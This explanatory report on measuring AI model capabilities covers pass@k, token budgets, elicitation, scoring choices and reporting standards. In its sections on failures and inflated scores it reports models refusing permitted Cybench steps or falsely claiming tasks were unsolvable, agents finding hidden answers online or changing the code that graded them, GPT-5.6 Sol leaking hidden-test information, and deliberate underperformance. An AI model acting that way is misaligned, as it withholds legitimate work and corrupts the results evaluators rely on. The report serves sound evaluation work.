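An evaluator with ten million tokens can spend them on one long serial run or on ten parallel runs of one million each. The usual score for parallel runs is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a model solved a task in c of n runs, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen runs failed. With three successes in ten runs, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

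Models with the same average pass@1 can have very different pass@10 scores. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, while a model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@10 of 20%. Results on real tests fall in between. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher took ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran it 100 more times on each. It solved none of them.

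McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones at the same total budget:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs (any correct) | Total tokens at which ten short runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
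| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

On tasks with many steps, short runs do badly until each has enough tokens to make real progress. The newest models gained least from splitting the budget into several short runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run, although the average difference was only a third of a problem.

The HealthBench figure of 78.4% is probably too high. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and when McFadyen and colleagues compared its scores with those of two stronger models, 17% were at least 0.2 too high and 18% at least 0.2 too low. Pass@10 needs only one favourable error, so these errors don't cancel out as they argue, though they would in an average. If ten answers each deserve 0.18 and each has a 17% chance of scoring above 0.38, there is an 84% chance that at least one wrongly counts as a success. The real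 effect is smaller because the errors clustered on particular questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, so the gain there is much more trustworthy.

About half of the runs behind this table also had oracle feedback, and a correct answer still counted after several rejected ones. Even the scores for one long run are therefore higher than an unaided user should expect.

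*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) later tested splits between these extremes on open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a small space, where an agent can keep improving its score. It ranked results with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

Making ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 points on this scale. If one person makes ten attempts and another makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the first person wins with odds of ten to one. Four coding agents at first gained more than this from extra tokens in a single session, but later gained less. Once that happens, it is better to use the tokens to start again than to continue. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach, which becomes increasingly hard to abandon.

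On one packing problem, the turning point for the open model Kimi K2.7 came at about 38 million tokens. A budget of 100 million tokens is 2.6 times that, which rounds to three sessions. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, or about 82% and 89% of comparisons won. An intermediate split also did best on a machine-learning benchmark. The turning point differed from task to task, so nobody can yet predict it from a general curve.

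### Which of these scores a user can match

Ten runs produce ten answers, but most users need one. Suppose the correct answer is 24, and four runs produce 18, three produce 24, and the other three each produce a different number.

- *pass@10* counts this as a success. A user can match it only with a reliable way to recognise the right answer.
- *Voting* returns the most common answer, 18, and fails. Anyone who can pay for the runs can vote, as Nori and colleagues did with o1-preview, but only when answers are short enough to compare. Two correct programs may not share a single line.
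- *Selection by a verifier* returns whichever answer a test program, a proof checker or another model prefers. The result depends on the verifier.

Verifiers need to be most accurate when correct answers are rare. If a model is right 5% of the time, a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones will accept 50 correct answers and about 48 wrong ones out of 1,000.

An attacker doesn't need a separate verifier, because a successful break-in gives access to the system. Oracle feedback and pass@k are therefore realistic for many cyber tasks, and a test that allows only one attempt could badly understate the risk. A mathematician who asks for a formal proof can check it by computer. Programmers can run their own tests, although these may miss faults that a benchmark's tests would catch. A patient with ten pieces of medical advice usually can't tell which is best, so the relevant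 score is the one for a single final answer.

### Settling on a number

Users who can check the result should look at cost per success, which Irregular proposed. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a company runs an agent 100 times at each of three budgets. With 2 million tokens per run, the runs cost $50 in total and two succeed, which is $25 per success. With 10 million, they cost $250 and 25 succeed, which is $10 per success. With 50 million, they cost $1,000 and 40 succeed, which is $25 per success. The company should stop each run at 10 million tokens and start a new one.

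AISI suggests that evaluators can use this low point to avoid overspending. But stopping there would miss 15 of the 40 successes in the example, so the resulting score isn't a good estimate of the most the model can do. To estimate that maximum, an evaluator should run a small sample of the longest tasks with a budget well above the usual one. If the score is still clearly rising at the end, the evaluator should raise the budget or treat the score as a lower bound. A flat curve at a small budget doesn't prove that the score has reached a plateau. *EdgeBench* (2026) found that average progress over 134 long tasks followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time, and such a curve starts out almost flat.

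A larger token budget can raise scores even when the runs that use the most tokens do worst. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) gave models the same accounting tasks under several token limits and found that higher limits raised scores. Within any one limit, the tasks that used more tokens had lower scores, presumably because they were harder. The models used only 65% of the largest budget on average, so a high limit costs less than it appears to.

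The number of runs per task also matters. If a model solves a task one time in five, five runs will all fail 33% of the time, and only 26% of the time will they produce the two successes that McFadyen and colleagues require for reach. Ten runs raise that to 62%. It makes sense to use the extra runs on tasks with mixed results, since more runs would add little for a task the model has solved five times out of five. AISI's free program optstop does this automatically. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) describes how it continues where results are uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

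## Finding out whether a low score reflects the model or the test

A model with plenty of tokens and several attempts may still score badly because it lacks the ability, or because of a broken tool, an unclear instruction or an overly strict grader. METR (2024) proposed a procedure for telling these causes apart in its guidelines for capability elicitation, published six months before o1-preview came out. The evaluator first runs the model on a set of development tasks, finds out why it fails and fixes as much as possible, and only then runs it on a separate set of test tasks.

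METR described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed it. Evaluators have since found many faults of the kind METR listed, some large enough to halve a score. They have also found models cheating, which can distort a result even more.

### Checking the replies and reading the runs

A program can do the first checks by counting the empty replies, the calls that reached the output cap and the answers that the grader couldn't parse. Running an older model with a known score through the same test also helps. If the older model does much worse than its known score, the fault is probably in the set-up.

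Patterns in the scores show which tasks to look at next. Success rates should fall gradually as tasks get harder, so a low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. METR also gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on the same task. Such erratic scores could come from ambiguous instructions, crashes or lucky guesses.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which a model serves a simulated airline customer. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then read the full record of each run and judged whether the grader should have accepted it, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

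Half of the 50 airline tasks had flaws. Nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without the flawed tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score is the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task would score 33%.

The agents scored 20.8% on the original 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 left after the flawed tasks were removed. That is an average of 10.4 tasks passed before the removal and 10 after, so the agents passed almost none of the flawed tasks, and the score nearly doubled because it was divided by half as many tasks. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original test measured only about half of the agents' ability. The original score was too low, but we don't know whether the agents would pass 40% of the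 flawed tasks if someone repaired them.

Nobody can read every run of a long test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests sampling both successes and failures. It also suggests including runs that hit a limit or a tool error, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. For some runs, reading the start and end is enough.

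Reading a few runs first is cheaper than finding a bug after paying for the full set. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of many agents, reports that the researchers found a major bug in a τ-Bench scaffold only after they had finished running it, and had to drop the scaffold from their analysis.

### Sorting the failures

METR's guidelines divide failures into three kinds:

| Kind | Examples | What the evaluator should do |
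|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions. The model refuses, or submits without checking its work when it has plenty of tokens left. | Fix it wherever it appears, including in the final test. |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. A fix for this task could hurt others. | Fix it on the development tasks. In the final test, either fix it again or let the failure stand. |
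| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, or can't use information from earlier in the run. | Try to fix it on the development tasks, but let it stand in the final test. |

METR gives some signs that a model's own behaviour has caused a spurious failure. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct the problem, and the model should err in the same direction each time. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a habit that a short instruction might correct, while one that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates probably has poor judgement.

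Even with these signs, the sorting can be difficult. Dubois and colleagues read some low-scoring runs to find out why a model had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench. The model sometimes declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, so they had a language model classify whole runs. Its labels matched a researcher's in 99.0% of 400 cases.

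When the researchers reviewed these results, they noticed that some models had abandoned tasks, claiming that the task was unsolvable or that the computer environment was faulty. They counted these runs as indirect refusals. That may often be right, but a model that couldn't solve the task might make the same claim. If a classifier and a human labeller both follow a definition that counts such runs as refusals, they can agree almost perfectly and still label real failures as spurious.

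Whether a failure counts as spurious also depends on whose results the evaluator wants to predict. METR treats refusals as spurious because a little further training would probably remove them. That makes sense if an attacker might steal the model's weights. For a customer who can use only the public product, refusals are part of what it does, so the score should include them.

### How much the fixes could add

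Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and the evaluator judges 70% of the 60 failures to be spurious, the share quoted in discussions of METR's o1 tests. That makes 42 spurious failures and 18 real ones. If every spurious failure became a success, the score would be 40 + 42 = 82%. In general, with a success rate s and a spurious share f,

highest score after fixes = s + f × (1 − s)

The true figure is probably lower, because a model that gets past one obstacle may then fail for a real reason that the obstacle had hidden. Of the 58 runs without a spurious failure, 40 succeeded, or 69%. If the 42 repaired runs succeed at the same rate, they add 29 successes, for a score of 69%. They might do worse, because tools have more chances to break during long and difficult tasks. If only half of them succeed, the score is 61%. Some of the faults may also be hard to fix.

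METR acknowledges in its *Resources* that errors in sorting the failures can move the estimate either way. If 10 of the 42 "spurious" failures are limits of the model, the highest possible score falls from 82% to 72%. If instead 10 of the 18 "real" failures have an easy fix, it rises to 92%.

METR's guidelines let an evaluator repair a fault and run the task again, patch the fault and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Counting the faulty runs as successes gives 82% immediately. That may suit a safety test, where underestimating the model is the more dangerous mistake, but it is too generous as an estimate of what the model can do.

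Rerunning only the failed tasks can raise the score even when nothing has been repaired. If a model has a 40% chance of passing each of 100 tasks and the evaluator reruns the 60 failures unchanged, about 24 will pass and the score will rise to about 64%. To measure what a repair adds, the evaluator should rerun the successful tasks too.

Grading errors are the exception, since the model has already answered correctly and only the mark needs to change. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 78% with Claude Code. Researchers then examined its failures, found grading errors or ambiguous instructions in eight tasks, and removed a ninth that depended on a dead web link. The score rose to 95%, with two failures left.

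Some of the errors came from how the benchmark's makers allowed for small differences between runs. They ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on the results. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, so a correct answer was marked wrong if it differed by even a tiny rounding error. The makers hadn't noticed this earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when they built the test. As scores approach 100%, bad tasks make up a growing share of the failures, so a test needs checking again even if it worked well for weaker models.

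An evaluator who looks only at failures will find only the errors that hurt the model. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, calls this procedure "highly biased". METR identified seven faulty tasks from failed runs, and dropping them raised the model's time horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Dropping the same tasks for GPT-5 also raised its time horizon by 28%, so the faults had lowered both results without affecting the comparison between the models.

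### Trying changes and fixing the protocol

After repairing the obvious faults, the evaluator can test other changes on the development tasks, ideally one at a time. If the evaluator changes the prompt and raises the output cap together, and the score rises by ten points, we can't tell whether the new prompt had any effect.

Suppose a model starts at 40% on 60 development tasks, with five runs of each. Repairing a tool raises the score to 49%, and raising the output cap brings it to 56%. Three further changes, to the effort setting, the prompt and the scaffold, give 57%, 55% and 57%. With 300 runs, chance alone can easily move a score by two or three points, so the evaluator has no good reason to prefer any of the last three versions. The effect of one setting can also depend on another, as with effort and the harness for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so it's worth trying one or two combinations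 before stopping.

Under METR's rule, the evaluator can stop once they have dealt with all spurious failures on the development tasks, and then with either every other major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this within a month. The team should then be able to say that it knows of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. A good way to test that claim is to have another team try. Better prompting can't rule out that a model is deliberately underperforming.

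The evaluator then fixes the protocol in writing before running the test tasks, including how to handle refusals, crashed runs and cheating. An evaluator who decides these cases later will already know which decision gives the preferred score and may be tempted to choose it.

METR still allows repairs to spurious failures during the final test. It recommends a written explanation for every failed run, which an outside reviewer can check against the record. If the model does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the protocol may fit the development tasks too closely. The evaluator can check by running a less heavily tuned version on the test tasks. CORE-Bench reserved a second set of papers to check, once an agent passed 80%, whether the high score carried over to new papers.

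### How scoring changes the result

An evaluator can get very different scores from the same replies. Suppose a model answers four questions 100 times each and is right 100, 92, 60 and 30 times. Its average accuracy is 70.5%. If a question counts as passed only when all 100 answers are right, the model scores 25%. It scores 50% if 90 correct answers are enough and 75% if 51 are. It scores 100% by pass@100, which needs just one correct answer per question.

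In Wharton's *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) showed this with real answers. They tested two chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times per prompt. Each question has four options, so they compared the results with the 25% expected from guessing. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o scored 5.1 points above that level when all 100 answers had to be right, 11.1 points above when at least 90 did, and 21.7 points above when at least 51 did. Only the last two differences were statistically significant.

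Meincke and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o did no better than guessing by the strictest standard, which requires getting a question right 100 times in a row. This comparison assumes a guesser who picks one option per question and repeats it all 100 times, which would score 25%. Someone who guessed afresh each time would score almost zero. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o was inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the model knew nothing about the questions.

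The pass mark also determined whether a change of prompt seemed to matter. The standard prompt told the model to write "The correct answer is" and then its choice. Removing this instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points when all 100 answers to a question had to be right. When only 51 had to be right, the score fell by 1.5 points, which could be chance. The model may have become less consistent, or the grader may have misread a few replies. A single misread reply fails a question under the strict standard, so an evaluator should rule out grading errors first.

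Average scores can also hide changes on particular questions. Meincke and colleagues compared a prompt that began "Please answer the following question" with one that began "I order you to answer". GPT-4o's accuracy with the polite prompt was 61 points higher on one question and 63 points lower on another, but the two prompts did about equally well over the whole set. Reasoning models might react less strongly, but the experiment didn't include any.

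### Scores that are too high

The work that uncovers hidden ability can also inflate a score, most simply when the evaluator tunes on the test tasks. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of success on each task whatever the prompt. The best of the 20 will score about 63% on average, by luck. On new tasks, its score will fall to about 50%.

Choosing the best agent for each task has a stronger effect. METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical "composite" agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent on that task. It was about 10 hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted to estimate the longest time horizon its tasks could measure, and doubted that anyone could build an agent nearly that good if it had only one attempt per task. Giving a model oracle feedback that users won't have also inflates its scores.

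Models can also find the answers without solving the task. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents found the hidden strings for capture-the-flag tasks in blog posts, or copied a software fix from a later version of the program still in the project's history. Other agents changed the code that scored them. Reading the successful runs is the only way to catch many of these cases, because the score looks the same as if the agent had solved the task.

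METR's 2024 guidelines call for more caution in dismissing successes than failures, since a developer who wanted a low score could declare many successes spurious. They recommend changing and rerunning a task only if it has a clear bug or a new human test shows that it is much easier than people thought. A high score alone isn't enough evidence that the model memorised a solution. Long word-for-word passages from a published solution would be better evidence, as would a high score in a run with poor reasoning.

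These rules work when cheating is rare. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting successful cheating as success would have raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes without changing METR's conclusions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

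| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure gives the time Sol achieved by following the rules, but Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes they were no different from the rest, and doing so removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Counting them as successes credits Sol with skills the tasks weren't meant to measure, although finding a hidden answer also takes some skill.

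Choosing a different formula can't recover the missing information. The evaluator needs to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks with every model in the comparison. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a clearer rule might help too. In this case, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks.

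### Comparing models fairly

Evaluators who compare two models have to decide what to hold equal, and their choice determines what the comparison measures. They can use identical prompts and scaffolds, put equal effort into getting the best from each model, or spend the same amount of money on each.

CORE-Bench shows how much a score can depend on the scaffold. Its team had run every model with their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, before the researcher Nicholas Carlini tried Claude Code. The table combines their results, before any manual correction of the grading, with costs from the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

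| Model | CORE-Agent | Cost | Claude Code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | $153 to $169 | 78% | $87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | $412 | 42% | $332 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | $92 | 62% | $68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | $100 | 47% | $66 |

Opus 4.1 scores nine points higher than Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent but 36 points lower with Claude Code. Each score comes from a single run of about 45 tasks, so the nine-point difference is only four tasks and could be luck, but the 36-point difference is too large to be luck.

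The CORE-Bench team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered the newer ones. METR tested Opus 4.5 on its own tasks and found no advantage for Claude Code. This makes the second explanation more likely, though the two teams used different kinds of tasks.

Testing two models under *identical conditions* shows what happens if someone replaces one with the other and changes nothing else. A company that had built its product around CORE-Agent, for example, would have had no reason to move from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. But the result is weak evidence of which model is more capable, since the shared prompt or scaffold may suit one of them better.

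*Equal effort* is more useful for comparing what the models can do. The evaluator might allow the same number of days and trial runs for each model, then use the best protocol for each. If trying both scaffolds counts as equal effort, Opus 4.5 wins by 78% to 51%. The same effort may still bring one model closer to its best than another, especially if the evaluators have years of experience with one developer's models. Corrections also require equal effort across models. The leaderboard lists a manually corrected score of 95.5% for Opus 4.5 and none for the other models, so the fair comparison is between Opus 4.5's uncorrected 78% and Sonnet 4.5's 62%.

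Comparing models at *equal cost* helps a buyer with a fixed budget. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.1 scored seven points more than Sonnet 4.5 but cost $412, over four times as much. That money would pay for four runs of Sonnet 4.5, which could close the gap if the buyer can tell which answers are right. The leaderboard's costs ignore the discount for repeated input, so a buyer should recalculate them with the prices they would pay.

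Two models with the same score can also fail in different ways, and some failures matter more to the user than others. On τ-Bench Airline, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same success rate. Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the airline's policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline choosing between them would learn more from those runs than from the overall score.

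## Reporting results and using them in safety decisions

People often quote a test score without the conditions that produced it. Suppose an outside team tests a new model on 90 hacking tasks, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 70% of them within ten attempts per task. With the public product's default settings and safety filters, and one attempt per task, the model solves 20%. With the filters off, high reasoning effort, a large token budget and ten attempts per task, it solves 60%. Both scores are correct, but they support different claims, and neither shows that the model is safely below the threshold.

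### Three kinds of claim

The 20% is an estimate of what a typical user gets, so the test should match ordinary use as closely as possible, with the same product, the default effort, one final answer and no oracle feedback. More elicitation would make the estimate less accurate, because most users don't spend weeks tuning a scaffold.

The 60% is a lower bound on what a skilled and well-funded user could get, because such a user could copy the team's protocol and might find a better one. Even a weak test can support a claim of this kind, since one genuine success is enough. McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators need results at both large and small token budgets. Results at large budgets show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, and results at small budgets show how easily people with little money could do the same.

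The third claim, that a model can't do something, is much harder to support because it covers every protocol a relevant user might try. METR avoided making this claim when it declined to give an upper bound for o1-preview. Even with a perfect protocol, a team can miss a capability by chance. If each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of success, a team that makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 500 attempts is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once.

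Developers still have to make decisions, so they need a more modest version of the third claim. They can treat a model as below a threshold if

measured score + allowance for chance + allowance for missed elicitation < threshold

In the example, the standard error on 90 tasks is about 5 points, so the team might allow 10 points for chance. Suppose later teams improved on the first team's scores for earlier models by up to 12 points. The total is 60 + 10 + 12 = 82%, well above the 70% threshold. Only a score below 48% would have supported the claim.

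The allowance for missed elicitation is the hardest to choose. GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points at max effort when ARC Prize changed the harness. A team that always allowed for a gap that large could clear only models that scored below 24%.

### How far academic papers lag behind

Academic papers on AI reach doctors, lawyers and officials who may read only the abstract. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) audits which models such papers test and how much they disclose about the settings.

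The audit searched OpenAlex, an index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. Of 112,303 records, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task and reported a number. The audit concentrated on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. A DeepSeek model extracted the details, and two people labelled a sample to check its work. A separate sample suggested that the search had found about 60% of the relevant papers.

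To measure the lag, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they compared the highest-rated model tested with the best publicly available model at the time of the test. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best models gained about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the gap is roughly ten months of progress. The gap also grew by about four points a year.

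The size of the gap is uncertain despite the large sample, because it depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Most papers don't state a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed one 180 days before publication. If they assumed no delay, the median gap rose to 14.84 points, and if they assumed a year, it fell to 3.83. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. Researchers who stated a date may have chosen models more carefully, or tests may typically happen more than 180 days before publication.

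Gringras and Salahshoor also counted "ChatGPT" with no version as GPT-3.5 Turbo, even in recent papers. Under this rule, 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 207 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others just wrote "ChatGPT", which could have been a later model. Choosing the version by date instead lowers the median gap for the whole sample to 9.01 points, so the original rule matters less than the assumed delay.

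The evidence on disclosure doesn't depend on either assumption. It comes from the 4,766 papers whose full text was available:

| Detail | Papers that disclosed it, where it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Date of the test | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

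The disclosure rates for reasoning effort and scaffolding were between those for tools and prompting strategy. Only 2.2% of papers on models that could reason stated in the abstract whether reasoning was on. The share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, but none of the 705 papers on education did so. Even the rate for prompting strategy is a lenient measure, because a paper counts if it describes its strategy at all, even a poor one.

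### From missing details to misstated capability

The full title of *Frontier Lag* refers to "capability misrepresentation", by which Gringras and Salahshoor mean a mismatch between claims and tests. They don't accuse anyone of bad faith. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, and that such claims became more common each year.

An unreported setting leads to a misstated capability only if the setting was poor, it affected the result, and the paper claimed more than the test showed. The audit has good evidence on the third condition but little on the first two. A paper may omit the reasoning mode because the model always reasons. The unreported setting may also have made no difference, as when larger token budgets barely improved HealthBench scores. An undisclosed protocol could even have been too generous, for example if the researchers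 counted the best of ten answers.

Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers with negative conclusions about AI used models further behind the best ones than papers with positive conclusions did, as would be expected if outdated models were a major cause of negative findings. They found no such difference. The models in the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best models, which is well within chance. A newer model might still have done better in any of these papers.

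A series of nine downgrades that takes a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9% illustrates how poor settings could add up. This is weak evidence about the size of the problem, because only three of the steps come from measured results on that benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model. The other six are estimates from related comparisons.

Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, and they acknowledge that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that readers often can't tell which kind of claim a score supports. For example, if a paper reports that GPT-4o mini failed at diagnosis but omits the settings, readers can't conclude that AI can't diagnose, nor can they conclude that the best current model could. It is safer to generalize from positive results, because if a weak model with poor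 settings can tutor students well, a stronger one probably can too.

As a remedy, they propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three essential items are the exact model version, the level of capability the paper claims to represent, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences in a typical paper. The checklist's separate specification treats the model version and the test date as essential, a conflict they haven't yet resolved. The checklist also needs additions for agents, since none of its headings mentions the token budget for a whole run, feedback during the test or the treatment of cheating.

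### Stating limits in a test report

A report on o1 from December 2024 is an early example of how evaluators can tell readers what a score doesn't show. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, tested the model before its release. (The UK institute has since become the AI Security Institute.)

The US institute gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, with up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested, a difference of only four tasks. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 15 from public sources and 32 developed privately. o1 solved 79% of those suited to a technical non-expert, while the best comparison model solved 90%. Both solved 46% of those at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

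The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff used a set of development tasks to find faults, adjusted the prompts, added simple ways to recover from errors and ran the full test. Some faults remained, so they went back to the development tasks before running the full test again.

The report warns that a version of o1 better optimised for tool use might score higher, and that users would probably find better techniques after release. The institutes also spent far less per task than hiring a human expert would have cost, so more attempts or a different agent might have raised the scores. The error bars show uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the agent's design. The report doesn't claim that o1 was safe to release.

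The results therefore support a lower bound on what o1 could do, but not an upper bound. o1's weaker score on the easier UK tasks may mean that some of the tool problems remained, since failures on easy tasks are one sign of poor elicitation, but it could also be due to chance.

METR's 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol faced a different problem, because the model's score could have been too high or too low. METR published a time horizon for each way of counting Sol's cheating, so readers could see how much that choice changed the result. The o1 report mostly gives only the direction of the possible error.

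### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns some of these good practices into commitments. They appear in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, republished by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The chapter covers developers of the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, and companies can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

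The Code defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". Companies that sign must use at least "state-of-the-art" methods that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as deliberate underperformance. The Code's examples include adapting computation at answer time, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

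Two minimum standards correspond closely to the first two kinds of claim. Evaluators must match, first, how people are likely to use the model, including its scaffold and tools, and second, the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse it. Releasing the model then requires something close to the third claim, that its risks are acceptable. For that decision, the Code requires a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation.

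The Code also sets conditions for the people who run the tests:

- *Time.* It suggests at least 20 working days for most risks and methods.
- *Resources.* Teams should have enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that lower the scores.
- *Access.* Where appropriate, teams should get the model's chains of thought and a version with the fewest safety measures.
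- *Outside evaluators.* Companies must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified.

Before release, the company sends a report to the EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules. The report must explain how the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Companies publish a summary for the public only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive details from it.

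OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have frameworks that link safeguards to levels of capability. A company that signs the Code must define its own measurable levels for each of the main risks, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and justify them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight developers, including these three, reported their elicitation against the Code's standard. The first entry, apparently for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in some tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. These disclosures are useful, but they don't show whether the elicitation was strong enough.

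The Code also leaves that question largely open. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but doesn't specify when an evaluator can stop or how large the safety margin should be. This is difficult partly because good elicitation depends on skill as well as rules. The UK's AI Security Institute has a checklist that covers fixing obvious failures, using tools properly and exhausting useful prompt techniques, but it treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

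The Code doesn't specify how capable a misuser to assume in these tests either. Its rules on protecting a model from theft are more specific, and describe one kind of attacker as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Evaluators who used that description would have to assume a great many attempts, because a tenth of that budget would pay for more than 10,000 runs at about $10 each, the average in AISI's cyber tests.

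### Thorough tests and cheap ones

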